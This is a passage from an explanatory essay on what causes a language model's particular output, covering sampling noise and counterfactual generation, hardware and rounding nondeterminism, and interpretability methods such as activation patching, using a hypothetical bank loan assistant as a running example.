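In the loan example, the logarithms of 0.55 and 0.45 are −0.60 and −0.80. If the noise is 0.40 for "deny" and 0.10 for "approve", the sums are −0.20 and −0.70, and the model outputs "deny" because its sum is larger. With the higher income, the logarithms are −1.61 and −0.22. The same noise then gives −1.21 and −0.12, so the model outputs "approve". If the noise for "deny" had been 1.90, the model would have output "deny" with either income.

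The bank's sampling program is also a fixed rule plus noise, since it lays the tokens along a line and uses one random number to pick a point on it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, who developed the Gumbel approach independently, point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) that the results of such a program depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. Suppose the bank allows a third answer, "refer", and the line runs from "deny" (0.40) through "refer" (0.30) to "approve" (0.30). A draw of 0.65 gives "refer". If a different application changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the same draw gives "approve", even though the probability of "refer" rose more than that of "approve".

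The Gumbel-max rule excludes such results. When the noise stays the same, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. With only two possible tokens, the line and the Gumbel-max rule give the same result, provided the tokens keep their order.

Reusing the same noise requires knowing what it was. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at each token, which takes little memory, and recreate the noise from it. Restarting from the same seed halfway through an answer would not work, because it would apply the first tokens' random numbers to later tokens.

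Ravfogel and colleagues can also analyze text whose noise nobody saved. The token in the text must have had the largest sum, so they draw a plausible value for that sum, draw lower values for all the other tokens, and subtract the model's scores to get the noise. This gives noise values that could have produced the text, though not necessarily the actual ones. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that inferring the noise this way always raises the counterfactual probability of the token the model actually produced.

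### What changes when the noise stays the same

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random noise, the story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, it followed the original for more than a sentence before diverging, and Maeve gets back her lost love, whereas Lyra loses her crew and family. Only the name was changed in this second version, so the name was a but-for cause of the ending. The version with new noise could not have established this, because the noise had changed as well.

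For a larger test, they took 2,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. They replaced one word or word-piece in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the text after each change. Across the 4,000 texts, reusing the old noise kept the continuations closer to the originals than new noise did. A line-based sampling program also kept them closer than new noise did, but not as close as the Gumbel-max rule.

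They also had Llama invent census records for 114 people with an income. The median income was the same for the men and the women. But when they changed a person's sex and kept the noise the same, they found a difference that the medians didn't show: most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the weights instead of the text. They used an editing method called MEMIT to make an older model, GPT2-XL, place the Louvre in Rome. The edit should not have affected unrelated sentences, but when they regenerated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the inferred noise, the new continuations differed from the old ones by a normalized edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. MEMIT had the smallest side effect of the methods they tried.

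They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the Louvre in Paris. With the edited weights, 54.6 percent of the new versions named Rome and 45.4 percent still named Paris. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. So the edit was enough to change the city in some sentences but not in others. This fits the loan example, where the earlier weights would have reversed the denial at a draw of 0.50 but not at 0.15.

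### Beckers's objection

Beckers, whose 2025 paper appeared at the KR conference in 2026, thinks both groups misunderstand what a language model is. He distinguishes three ways to interpret one.

On the literal reading, a model runs on a deterministic machine that calculates its "random" numbers from a seed. What the model would have said to another prompt then depends on whatever set the seed. If the clock set it, the model might have said one thing on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people want to know.

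Simmons prefers the idealized reading, in which the token itself is random and the program that selects it only approximates this randomness. Computer scientists commonly interpret programs that use random numbers this way. People treat coins similarly. Simmons observes that physics determines how a coin lands, and that we think of it as random because we toss it in ways that stop us from telling which starting states lead to heads.

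Beckers criticizes the noise-preserving method for falling between these two readings. The method includes the sampling program in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but it also lets researchers replace the program with the Gumbel-max rule and treat the result as the same model. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what a particular system would have done, because the Gumbel-max noise attributed to a text never existed if a different program produced the text.

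To work out the idealized reading, Beckers uses what he calls nondeterministic causal models. In Pearl's models, a variable's causes and the noise together fix its value, whereas in Beckers's the causes fix only the probabilities of its possible values. A token keeps its actual value if all its causes would have been the same; otherwise its value is drawn again with the usual probabilities. Every token in an answer depends on the whole prompt, so if even one word of the prompt changes, all the tokens are drawn again. We can therefore find out what a model might have said to another prompt by giving it that prompt, even if it is a commercial model whose code is secret.

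Suppose an extra space in the loan application would have left P(deny) at 0.55. Oddly, Beckers's rule gives the denial only a 55 percent chance with the extra space, although the denial is certain with the original text and the space had no effect on the model's probabilities. He could reply that the denial is certain only because it has already happened, and that a random process need not give the same result in a different case. This is reasonable if the process is fundamentally random, but less convincing for software that used the number 0.50 and would have used it again with the extra space.

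### What Beckers concedes

Beckers doesn't regard the methods as rivals. He accepts that Pearl's models suit cases where randomness comes from our ignorance of a deterministic mechanism, and that counterfactual stability can be useful. For example, Chatzi's group has used shared noise to compare models with fewer samples. But Beckers denies that a preference for similar answers is part of the general meaning of "what would have happened".

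Beckers gives the example of a process that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely under either of two inputs. If it picked 1 under one input, counterfactual stability requires that it would have picked 1 under the other. On Beckers's account, it might have picked any number. He also objects that the Gumbel-max rule adds preferences among outcomes that stability does not require. In one of his examples, three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the process chose the second. Under another input, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows them to stay at those values after the observation, but the Gumbel-max rule changes them to 0.35, 0 and 0.65, and nothing in the observation explains the change.

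His main practical worry is about explanations. The bank explains a denial by looking for small changes to the application that would have led to a different answer. A method that favors the original answer makes such changes harder to find.

### Three answers to the applicant

The middle column of the table below covers our applicant. The last column covers the reverse case, in which a higher-income applicant was unlucky to be denied and wonders what would have happened with a lower income.

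| Assumption about the draw | Our applicant: chance of "deny" with the higher income | Reversed case: chance of "deny" with the lower income |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded the draw and keeps it | 0 | 1 |
| The bank infers the draw from the answer | 0.36 | 1 |
| The assistant draws again | 0.20 | 0.55 |

As before, the recorded draw of 0.50 would certainly have led to "approve". If the bank knows only that the draw was below 0.55, the chance of "deny" is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. If the assistant draws again, the new answer is independent of the old one, and the chance of "deny" is 0.20.

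The values 0 and 0.36 are answers to the same question, based on different amounts of information. If the bank later finds a log of the draw, the 0.36 will become either 0 or 1. No log could change the 0.20, because it concerns a draw that hasn't happened. The bank should therefore give the applicant the 0.20 if she is thinking of applying again with a higher income, and one of the other two values if she is asking about the decision it has already made.

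The reversed case favors keeping the draw. If the assistant denied an applicant with a higher income, most people would say it would also have denied the same applicant with a lower one. Beckers's general account gives this only a 55 percent chance. He can add an optional filter, counterfactual stability, which removes any outcome whose probability grew by a smaller factor than the original answer's did. In the reversed case, the filter removes "approve" and raises the chance of "deny" to 100 percent. For our applicant, it removes nothing, and the chance stays at 20 percent.

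However, the filter can give counterfactual denial rates that don't match the assistant's actual ones. If 55 of 100 runs of the original application end in denial, the filter implies that 20 percent of those 55 would still have been denials with the higher income, and that none of the 45 approvals would have become denials. That makes 11 denials, but the assistant actually denies the higher-income application 20 times in 100. When the bank infers the draw instead, 36 percent of the 55 denials would have stood, which is 20. Beckers can say that he designed the filter for special purposes, but a bank that needs its counterfactual answers to match its actual denial rates should not use it here.

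The choice of reading also affects the earlier finding that the input was a but-for cause. That finding depends on holding the draw at 0.50, which means the model would have approved the loan at the higher income. On Beckers's reading, the higher income might have led to either answer. The bank can then say that the lower income raised the chance of a denial from 0.20 to 0.55, but not that the applicant would have got the loan with the higher income.

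### Where the course of an answer is settled

A model makes a separate random draw for every token in a long response, and most of these draws probably affect only the wording. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the draws that change the final answer. At each token of a GPT-3.5 response, they substituted each of the likely alternatives and had the model finish the response many times. They then estimated how probable each final answer was at every point.

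For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most probable through the first part of the reasoning. At the 34th token, the probability shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues call such points forking tokens and found many of them across seven tasks. Some are unsurprising. A model asked to name the British head of state will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it has written "The current year is 2021" and King Charles if it has written "2024". Other forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces.

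They concluded that the course of an answer is much more chaotic than the model's final confidence suggests. Eric Bigelow also led a later paper, *Forking Fast* (2026), which partly corrects this conclusion. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues applied the method to 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion weights each, generating 1.77 billion tokens. They completed the answer 200 times for every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent, at each token for one model and at each sentence for the other.

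The probabilities seemed to jump at almost every step when they were estimated from few completions, but with hundreds the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The error shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of completions, as it would if it came from sampling alone, so most of the apparent jumps were measurement noise. The forks were real, but the researchers effectively missed them when they checked only every 16th token with 30 completions each time, because their estimates near the forks were so poor.

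*Forking Fast* also cites *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, and *Thought Branches* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, as evidence that some steps in a model's reasoning strongly affect the outcome and many others matter much less. The results in *Forking Fast* itself cover only fairly short answers to multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for the long reasoning of current assistants.

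Suppose the loan assistant wrote a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict. Halfway through, it is equally likely to describe the applicant's income as "stable" or "irregular". After "stable" it denies the loan in 5 percent of completions, and after "irregular" in 95 percent. If it drew "irregular" and then denied the loan, the case for calling that draw a cause of the denial is much stronger than the case for any of the hundreds of others in the paragraph. If the chance of denial had instead risen by a fraction of a percent at each word, no single draw would stand out, and we would have to say that many draws together led to the denial.

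But these experiments do not quite identify the cause of a particular answer. *Forking Fast* generated its original answers by taking the likeliest token at every step, so no random draw had selected the forking tokens. The researchers found places where a draw would have mattered. They also used new draws for everything after the fork, as Beckers recommends, so they learned how the chance of each final answer changed. To learn what this particular answer would have been after "stable", they would have needed to keep the same noise for the later tokens, as Chatzi and colleagues do.

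### When to blame chance

The draw passed the same but-for test as the income and the weights, so it was a cause of our applicant's denial in the same sense they were. This holds whether the number came from a calculation or a physical source of randomness, as long as the system used it and would have responded differently to another number.

However, the but-for test counts a draw as a cause even when almost any other draw would have given the same output. If P(deny) had been 0.999, a draw of 0.9995 would still have produced "approve", so the actual draw would pass the test. Yet it would be misleading to tell the applicant that she was denied because of chance, since 999 out of 1,000 draws would have led to the same answer. If P(deny) had been 0.001 and the model had still denied the loan, "bad luck" would be the most informative short answer, because the weights and the input would explain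 why a denial was possible, but only the draw would explain why it happened.

Our applicant's case is near the middle. If she asks why she was denied when an identical application was approved an hour later on the same model and machines, the full explanation is that the two draws differed. Her draw of 0.50 may itself have causes, such as a seed and perhaps other customers' requests, but none of them would involve her finances. The draw can cause the decision without being a reason for it, which is also why sampling is a poor model of choosing.

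If the bank kept no record of the draw, it can still say that chance played a part, since it knows some draws would have led to an approval. But it can't say whether a higher income would have reversed this denial, only that the probability of a reversal is about 64 percent. If the question is about the bank's general practice, such as whether the assistant treats lower incomes too harshly, the draws behind individual answers don't matter, and the bank should explain the probabilities.

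The bank is also responsible for the part that chance played, because it could have set the temperature to zero or sent every application with a probability near one half to a human reviewer. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of a draw of 0.50 can reasonably ask why the bank did neither.

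## Whether the hardware is a cause

Suppose the bank responds to the applicant's complaint by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw. The same application could still get different answers, as happens with identical prompts on many commercial services. If the weights and the text are the same, the difference must come from the machines, their software or the load on them.

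### From rounding to other people's requests

Because computers round after each addition, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

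The effect also occurs with ordinary numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Between 1 and 2, the numbers BF16 can represent are 0.0078125 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078125. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

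A model performs a huge number of additions to score one word, and their order depends on how the software divides the work among a processor's cores. When the server handles many requests at once, each core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. With few requests, that method would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results.

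The number of requests depends on how many other people are using the service, so a stranger's question can change the word the applicant receives, even though none of its text is used to compute her answer.

### One prompt a thousand times

To measure the variation, Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City".

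The company then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition for one request no longer depended on how many others the server was handling. With this change, all 1,000 answers were the same. The repaired software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version and 42 seconds after further work.

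In Woodward's terms, the repair was an intervention. It left the model, the prompt and the temperature unchanged and cut the link between batch size and the order of addition. The variation disappeared, which is strong evidence that this link had caused it. Because the company replaced several operations together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The repaired system still used parallel threads, and its answers did not vary. This also counts against a popular explanation, that the variation comes from the timing of those threads. If a processor added partial results in whatever order its cores finished, the total could change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from their paper to dispute it. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor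 (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. It explains that the software for running a language model normally combines partial results in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict this, because they varied the GPU type, GPU count and batch size, but not the timing. Timing could still matter in software that adds results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab says that a few common operations do this, but that the main one used in language models is part of training.

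Feng describes a network in which apparently unrelated things help to produce an answer, and other customers' traffic is a good example. Yet engineers identified the connection between that traffic and the output, removed it and measured the result.

### Differences between chips

Different chips can produce different outputs even when the computation doesn't depend on batch size. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that the same small model, run with the same batch-invariant software on two GPUs of the same architecture, produced different outputs in about 58 percent of calls.

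In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran four models on NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI210 chips, using the same weights and inputs and always taking the most likely token. Only 6 to 14 percent of the models' scores matched exactly between the two chips. For Jais, whose answers averaged 12.5 tokens, 93.5 percent of answers were still identical. The figure was 34.4 percent for OLMoE, whose answers ran to 1,024 tokens, and 16.4 and 0.8 percent for the other two models.

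To find the source of the mismatch, Fuadi and colleagues examined a single matrix multiplication with 15,552 results. With each manufacturer's standard software, 14,738 differed between the chips. Fixing the order in which the software combined large blocks of numbers didn't help. But when both chips added the numbers one at a time in the same order, every result matched. They conclude that the difference lies in how each chip's matrix instructions add numbers within a block, which ordinary software settings don't control.

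Higher precision also reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran models at a temperature of zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, more than 90 percent of the problems in a mathematics test produced different text on at least two set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in the more precise FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses a similar measure for three types of GPU, counting a problem as divergent if any pair disagrees. Adding set-ups can only raise such a percentage, so it is not the chance that two particular runs will differ.

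The effect of changing one chip's precision can depend on the other chip's precision. When Fuadi and colleagues switched only the AMD chip to FP32, the share of OLMoE answers that were identical on the two chips stayed at about a third, but it rose to 98.4 percent when they used FP32 on both.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Overall accuracy often hardly changes with the hardware, even when many individual outputs do. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two GPUs, and all nine rechecked conclusions still held. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared NVIDIA's H200 with AMD's MI300X. Changing the temperature on one chip moved accuracy 1.3 to 9.4 times as much as changing the chip did.

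Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens in parallel over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. They compared two types of GPU and three precisions. On question-answering tests, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the standard deviation between GPUs was 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for the other, a net difference of five or six problems.

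Individual answers changed even when accuracy stayed the same. One question asked what is most likely in regions where the wind blows from the ocean to the shore. The correct answer was heavier rainfall, but one model chose "frequent hurricanes" at 8-bit precision and "cold temperatures" at both 16-bit precisions. Both answers were wrong, so the score didn't change. Accuracy can also stay the same when one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right.

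Fang and colleagues also report "sample-level" standard deviations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, which measure the spread between different questions under a single setting. They cite these figures as evidence of much greater instability, but a model that answers 73 percent of questions correctly has a spread of about 0.44 even if it gives the same answers on every chip. Their count of how often answers flip when the batch size changes is better evidence, though it doesn't cover GPU type.

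Averages are less stable on small tests with long answers. Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across their 12 set-ups. The test had only 30 problems, so each one moved the score by 3.3 points. The answers were also thousands of tokens long, so an early difference in wording could grow.

The hardware can also affect an answer through the weights. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Moving the teacher from the NVIDIA chip to the AMD chip changed the student's answers to 431 questions, or 3.1 percent of a test, and its accuracy by 0.2 points. Repeating the training with the NVIDIA teacher produced exactly the same student, so the changes came from the teacher's chip. Changing the order of the training data changed 2,445 answers.

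For the bank, an unchanged approval rate after a move to new machines therefore doesn't show that the same people are getting loans.

### A rounding shift in the loan example

Now suppose the bank samples at a temperature of 1 again, and that a busier server would have shifted P(deny) from 0.5500 to 0.5499. That shift changes the answer only if the draw falls between the two numbers, a 1 in 10,000 chance. The actual draw was 0.50, so the assistant would have denied the loan on either server, and the server's load was not a but-for cause. If the draw had been 0.54995, the load would have been a but-for cause, along with the input, the weights and the draw.

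Rounding is more likely to change at least one token in a longer answer. If the assistant writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and each has a 0.01 percent chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Most changes might affect only the wording, but a change at a forking token could change the verdict.

Real shifts can be much larger. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave each about 46.6 percent. These figures imply that "know" scored 0.125 higher than "have" in the first run and that the two were nearly tied in the second. In BF16, 0.125 is one rounding step for scores between 16 and 32. The same change in the loan assistant's scores would shift P(deny) by about 3 percentage points, so the draw would have about a 3 in 100 chance of falling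 in the gap.

The same step matters far less when one token is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.999, it changes the probability by only about 0.0001. This helps explain why Lemley and Cooper got the same text of the *Harry Potter* book on all the hardware they tried. They warn that a different precision, or a different way of storing intermediate results, could still change which token ranks first.

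At a temperature of zero, rounding matters only if it changes which word has the higher score. "Deny" leads by 0.20, so one shift of 0.125 against it would not change the answer, but two would. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes chance from most applicants' decisions, but when the scores are nearly tied, the decision can still depend on the hardware.

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make exact repeatability their default goal, because a single repeatable answer hides the model's uncertainty. Their concern is valid here, because with the repaired software and a temperature of zero, the assistant would deny this application every time, and nobody would see that "approve" had a probability of 0.45. But the applicant can reasonably want a decision that doesn't depend on how many other people are using the service. The bank could give her that and still record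 the probabilities.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In all these examples, the machines worked as intended. But in August and September 2025, some users received worse answers from Claude because the machines running it did not. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This initially affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. After a routine change on August 29 to how traffic was distributed, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. Once a user's request had reached the wrong servers, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had far more trouble than others.

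On August 25, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips, which caused the second fault. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

Anthropic's engineers exposed the third fault in August, when they removed a workaround for the earlier problem in which the most likely token sometimes disappeared, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. This fault was a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

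None of the three faults was a broken chip, so "hardware" has to include the software and settings that run it. The weights still contributed to every bad answer, but they don't explain why the answers got worse, since the same model worked normally on unaffected servers. Engineers also tested the third fault more directly, with a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

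Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, partly because each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Its tests also missed much of the damage because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The third fault was especially hard to isolate because its behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so the company's causal claim is weaker for that model.

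Claude's decline in August therefore had three causes, but the second fault alone could explain why a Thai greeting appeared in an English reply.

### When the machines explain an answer

The server is a background condition of the applicant's denial if any properly working server would have returned the same word. This is true here, with a draw of 0.50 and a rounding shift of 0.0001, so a letter that mentioned the server would only distract her from her income.

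The running conditions best explain an answer when they are what differs between the cases being compared. If the bank submits the same application twice at a temperature of zero and gets "deny" and then "approve", the weights and the text can't explain the difference, because neither changed. A fuller explanation would add that the two words had nearly equal probabilities, since the same change in load would not have affected the answer if one word had been much more likely. The running conditions also explain an answer when a fault has pushed the probabilities far from what the model would normally produce, even if those normal probabilities were not close.

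To tell these cases apart, the bank needs to record the chip type, software version, batch size and random draw for each decision, so that an engineer can rerun it, changing one of these at a time. Without that record, a rerun that returns "approve" shows that the denial was not inevitable, but not whether the server's load, a software update or the draw changed the result.

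## Whether the cause can be located inside the weights

Suppose the bank kept the record it needed. An engineer has confirmed that any working server would have returned "deny" with a draw of 0.50, and that a higher income would have led to approval. The applicant may still ask how the model got from her income figure to the answer internally. Feng would reply that the whole network produced the answer and no single neuron was responsible. Researchers can test that claim by changing one part of a model at a time.

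The weights are the same for every application the model processes, but the internal values differ. These are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the input on the way to the final scores. Most experiments therefore change internal values and leave the weights unchanged.

### Copying a value from one run into another

The standard test is activation patching, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat as another name for an interchange intervention. The researcher sets an internal variable to the value it would have had with a different input. For the loan assistant, the test has four steps:

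1. Run the model on the actual application and note how far the score for "deny" is ahead of the score for "approve". This lead is 0.20.
2. Run the model on the application with the higher income and store its internal values. The lead is now −1.39, because "approve" is ahead.
3. Run the actual application again, but overwrite the value of one part, H, with the stored value. Let the model compute everything after H as usual.
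4. Compare the new lead with the original one.

The effect of H is

effect(H) = lead(actual) − lead(actual, with H from the other run)

Suppose H is a group of neurons whose value tracks whether the income covers the repayments, and patching it changes the lead to −1.07. That is a change of 1.27, or 80 percent of the 1.59 difference between the two runs. P(deny) falls from 0.55 to 0.26, so the draw of 0.50 would have given "approve". The value of H was therefore a but-for cause of the denial, just as the income figure was. The two causes are compatible because the income had most of its effect through H.

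The part of a network responsible for an output can be a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. Geiger and his co-authors describe a network trained to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs match or both differ. A person might first check whether the objects in each pair are the same and then compare the results. Researchers could not find these intermediate steps in any set of neurons, but they found them in weighted combinations of neurons by rotating the coordinates of a layer. So Feng may often be right that no single neuron is responsible, but a combination of neurons can still do one identifiable job.

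### When testing one part at a time misleads

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose two groups of neurons, A and B, both track the low income, and either alone is enough to keep "deny" the more likely output.

| Values copied from the higher-income run | Lead of "deny" | P(deny) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| A and B | −1.39 | 0.20 |

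If either of two groups of components is enough to produce an output, an engineer who patched one group at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, removing only the lightning or only the match would not prevent a forest fire that either would have started.

Some parts of a model take over a job only when another part stops doing it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, copied "Mary" into the answer. Disabling these heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had done little before now copied the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found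 similar repairs, which they called the Hydra effect, after removing whole attention layers from a larger model.

Disabling the copying heads therefore shows what the model does without them, including how the backup heads compensate. To learn what the copying heads contributed to the original answer, a researcher can disable them while holding the backup heads at the values they had in the original run. Halpern's 2015 definition of causation allows this step, which he uses to show that Suzy's rock, not Billy's, broke the bottle.

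Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that because parts can interact, a complete causal account of n parts requires a run for every combination of them, or 2ⁿ runs. Ten parts require 1,024 runs. GPT-2 small, divided coarsely into its 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons, has about 10⁴⁷ combinations. Nobody could run them all, which is a problem for the advice to map dependencies instead of looking for causes.

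If a patch that copies a single value turns "deny" into "approve", that value made a difference, whatever patching other combinations would have shown. Showing that a part did *not* matter may require many more runs.

### Matryoshka attribution

Researchers can't test every combination of parts, so they need a way to find the important ones. Patching each part separately requires a run per part and misses backup parts. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each value. They cover all the parts at once, but can be wrong about larger changes. In mask learning, researchers train switches to disable as many parts as possible while keeping the answer the same. This takes a lot of tuning and usually a new round of training for each number of parts kept.

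Arora and his co-authors developed a form of mask learning that ranks the parts for every size at once. Each part H has a score s. At each training step, the program takes a pair of inputs, picks a random number k, and gives each part a setting between 0 and 1:

α(H) = σ(s(H) + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

It chooses c so that the settings add up to k. Each part then takes a mixture of two values:

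α × (its own value) + (1 − α) × (its value in the other run)

If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their settings are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. The program measures how well the mixed run preserves the original answer, then adjusts the scores to preserve it better on the next run. This produces a ranking in which the best set of any size contains all the smaller best sets.

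They compared their method with one-at-a-time patching, several gradient methods and two other forms of mask learning. The test was the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as arithmetic and completing sentences with the right name. The benchmark keeps the top k parts at their own values, patches the rest, and calculates

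share kept = [lead(k) − lead(0)] / [lead(all) − lead(0)]

It then averages this share over set sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent of the parts. Arora and colleagues report an average of 5.6 on the official hidden test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test questions, their method beat every baseline they ran, by statistically significant margins.

An average can exceed 1 because a small set of parts may leave out others that worked against the original answer. In the loan example, lead(0) is −1.39 and lead(all) is 0.20. If a small set gave "deny" a lead of 1.79 by leaving out parts that favored approval, the share kept would be 3.18/1.59, or 2. Arora's group regards this as a flaw in the benchmark. They added a measure that records only whether the original answer is still ahead and that counts small sets more heavily. By this measure, their method did better than Integrated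 Gradients, an established gradient method, for some kinds of parts and slightly worse for others.

The rankings also carried over between related tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Arora's group also applied the method to weights. They found that resetting about 1 percent of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values before its final training removed one trained behavior while largely preserving other abilities.

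These results count against the idea that every part of a network matters equally to every answer. But the low-ranked parts still run, using values from the other input, so a high-ranked set helps explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other, but not how it can answer at all. The scores also cover many pairs of inputs together. They could show which parts usually matter when income affects a loan decision, but not necessarily which parts mattered in the applicant's own case, which is what she asked about. Arora and his colleagues leave scores for individual examples to future work.

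### Tracing a single answer

In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces an individual answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network to imitate the model's neurons using many more features, each tending to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the final word, and drew the most important connections as an attribution graph.

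The graph for this prompt led from Dallas to features for Texas, and from the word "capital" to features that favored naming a capital. Both groups strengthened "Austin". A more direct connection also ran from Dallas to "Austin".

Since the graph describes the substitute network, Lindsey's team had to check it against the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features, "Austin" became less likely. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This method is activation patching with features in place of neurons. The results are good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward naming the city and did not rely only on the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

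"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples come from these successes. Even a successful graph leaves out whatever the substitute network used to build it fails to reproduce. It also doesn't explain why the model's attention heads use some earlier words and not others, although that choice may be the interesting part of the computation.

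In 2026, Arora, Wu and two colleagues introduced *ADAG*, a method for describing attribution graphs automatically. In another paper that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argued that small circuits can also consist of ordinary neurons. If that holds widely, researchers would have less need for a substitute network, which would remove one source of error.

### Several explanations of one network

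Even when an explanation passes a causal test, a different explanation might pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and which neurons carried them out.

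The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when the rest was deleted. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under patching. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

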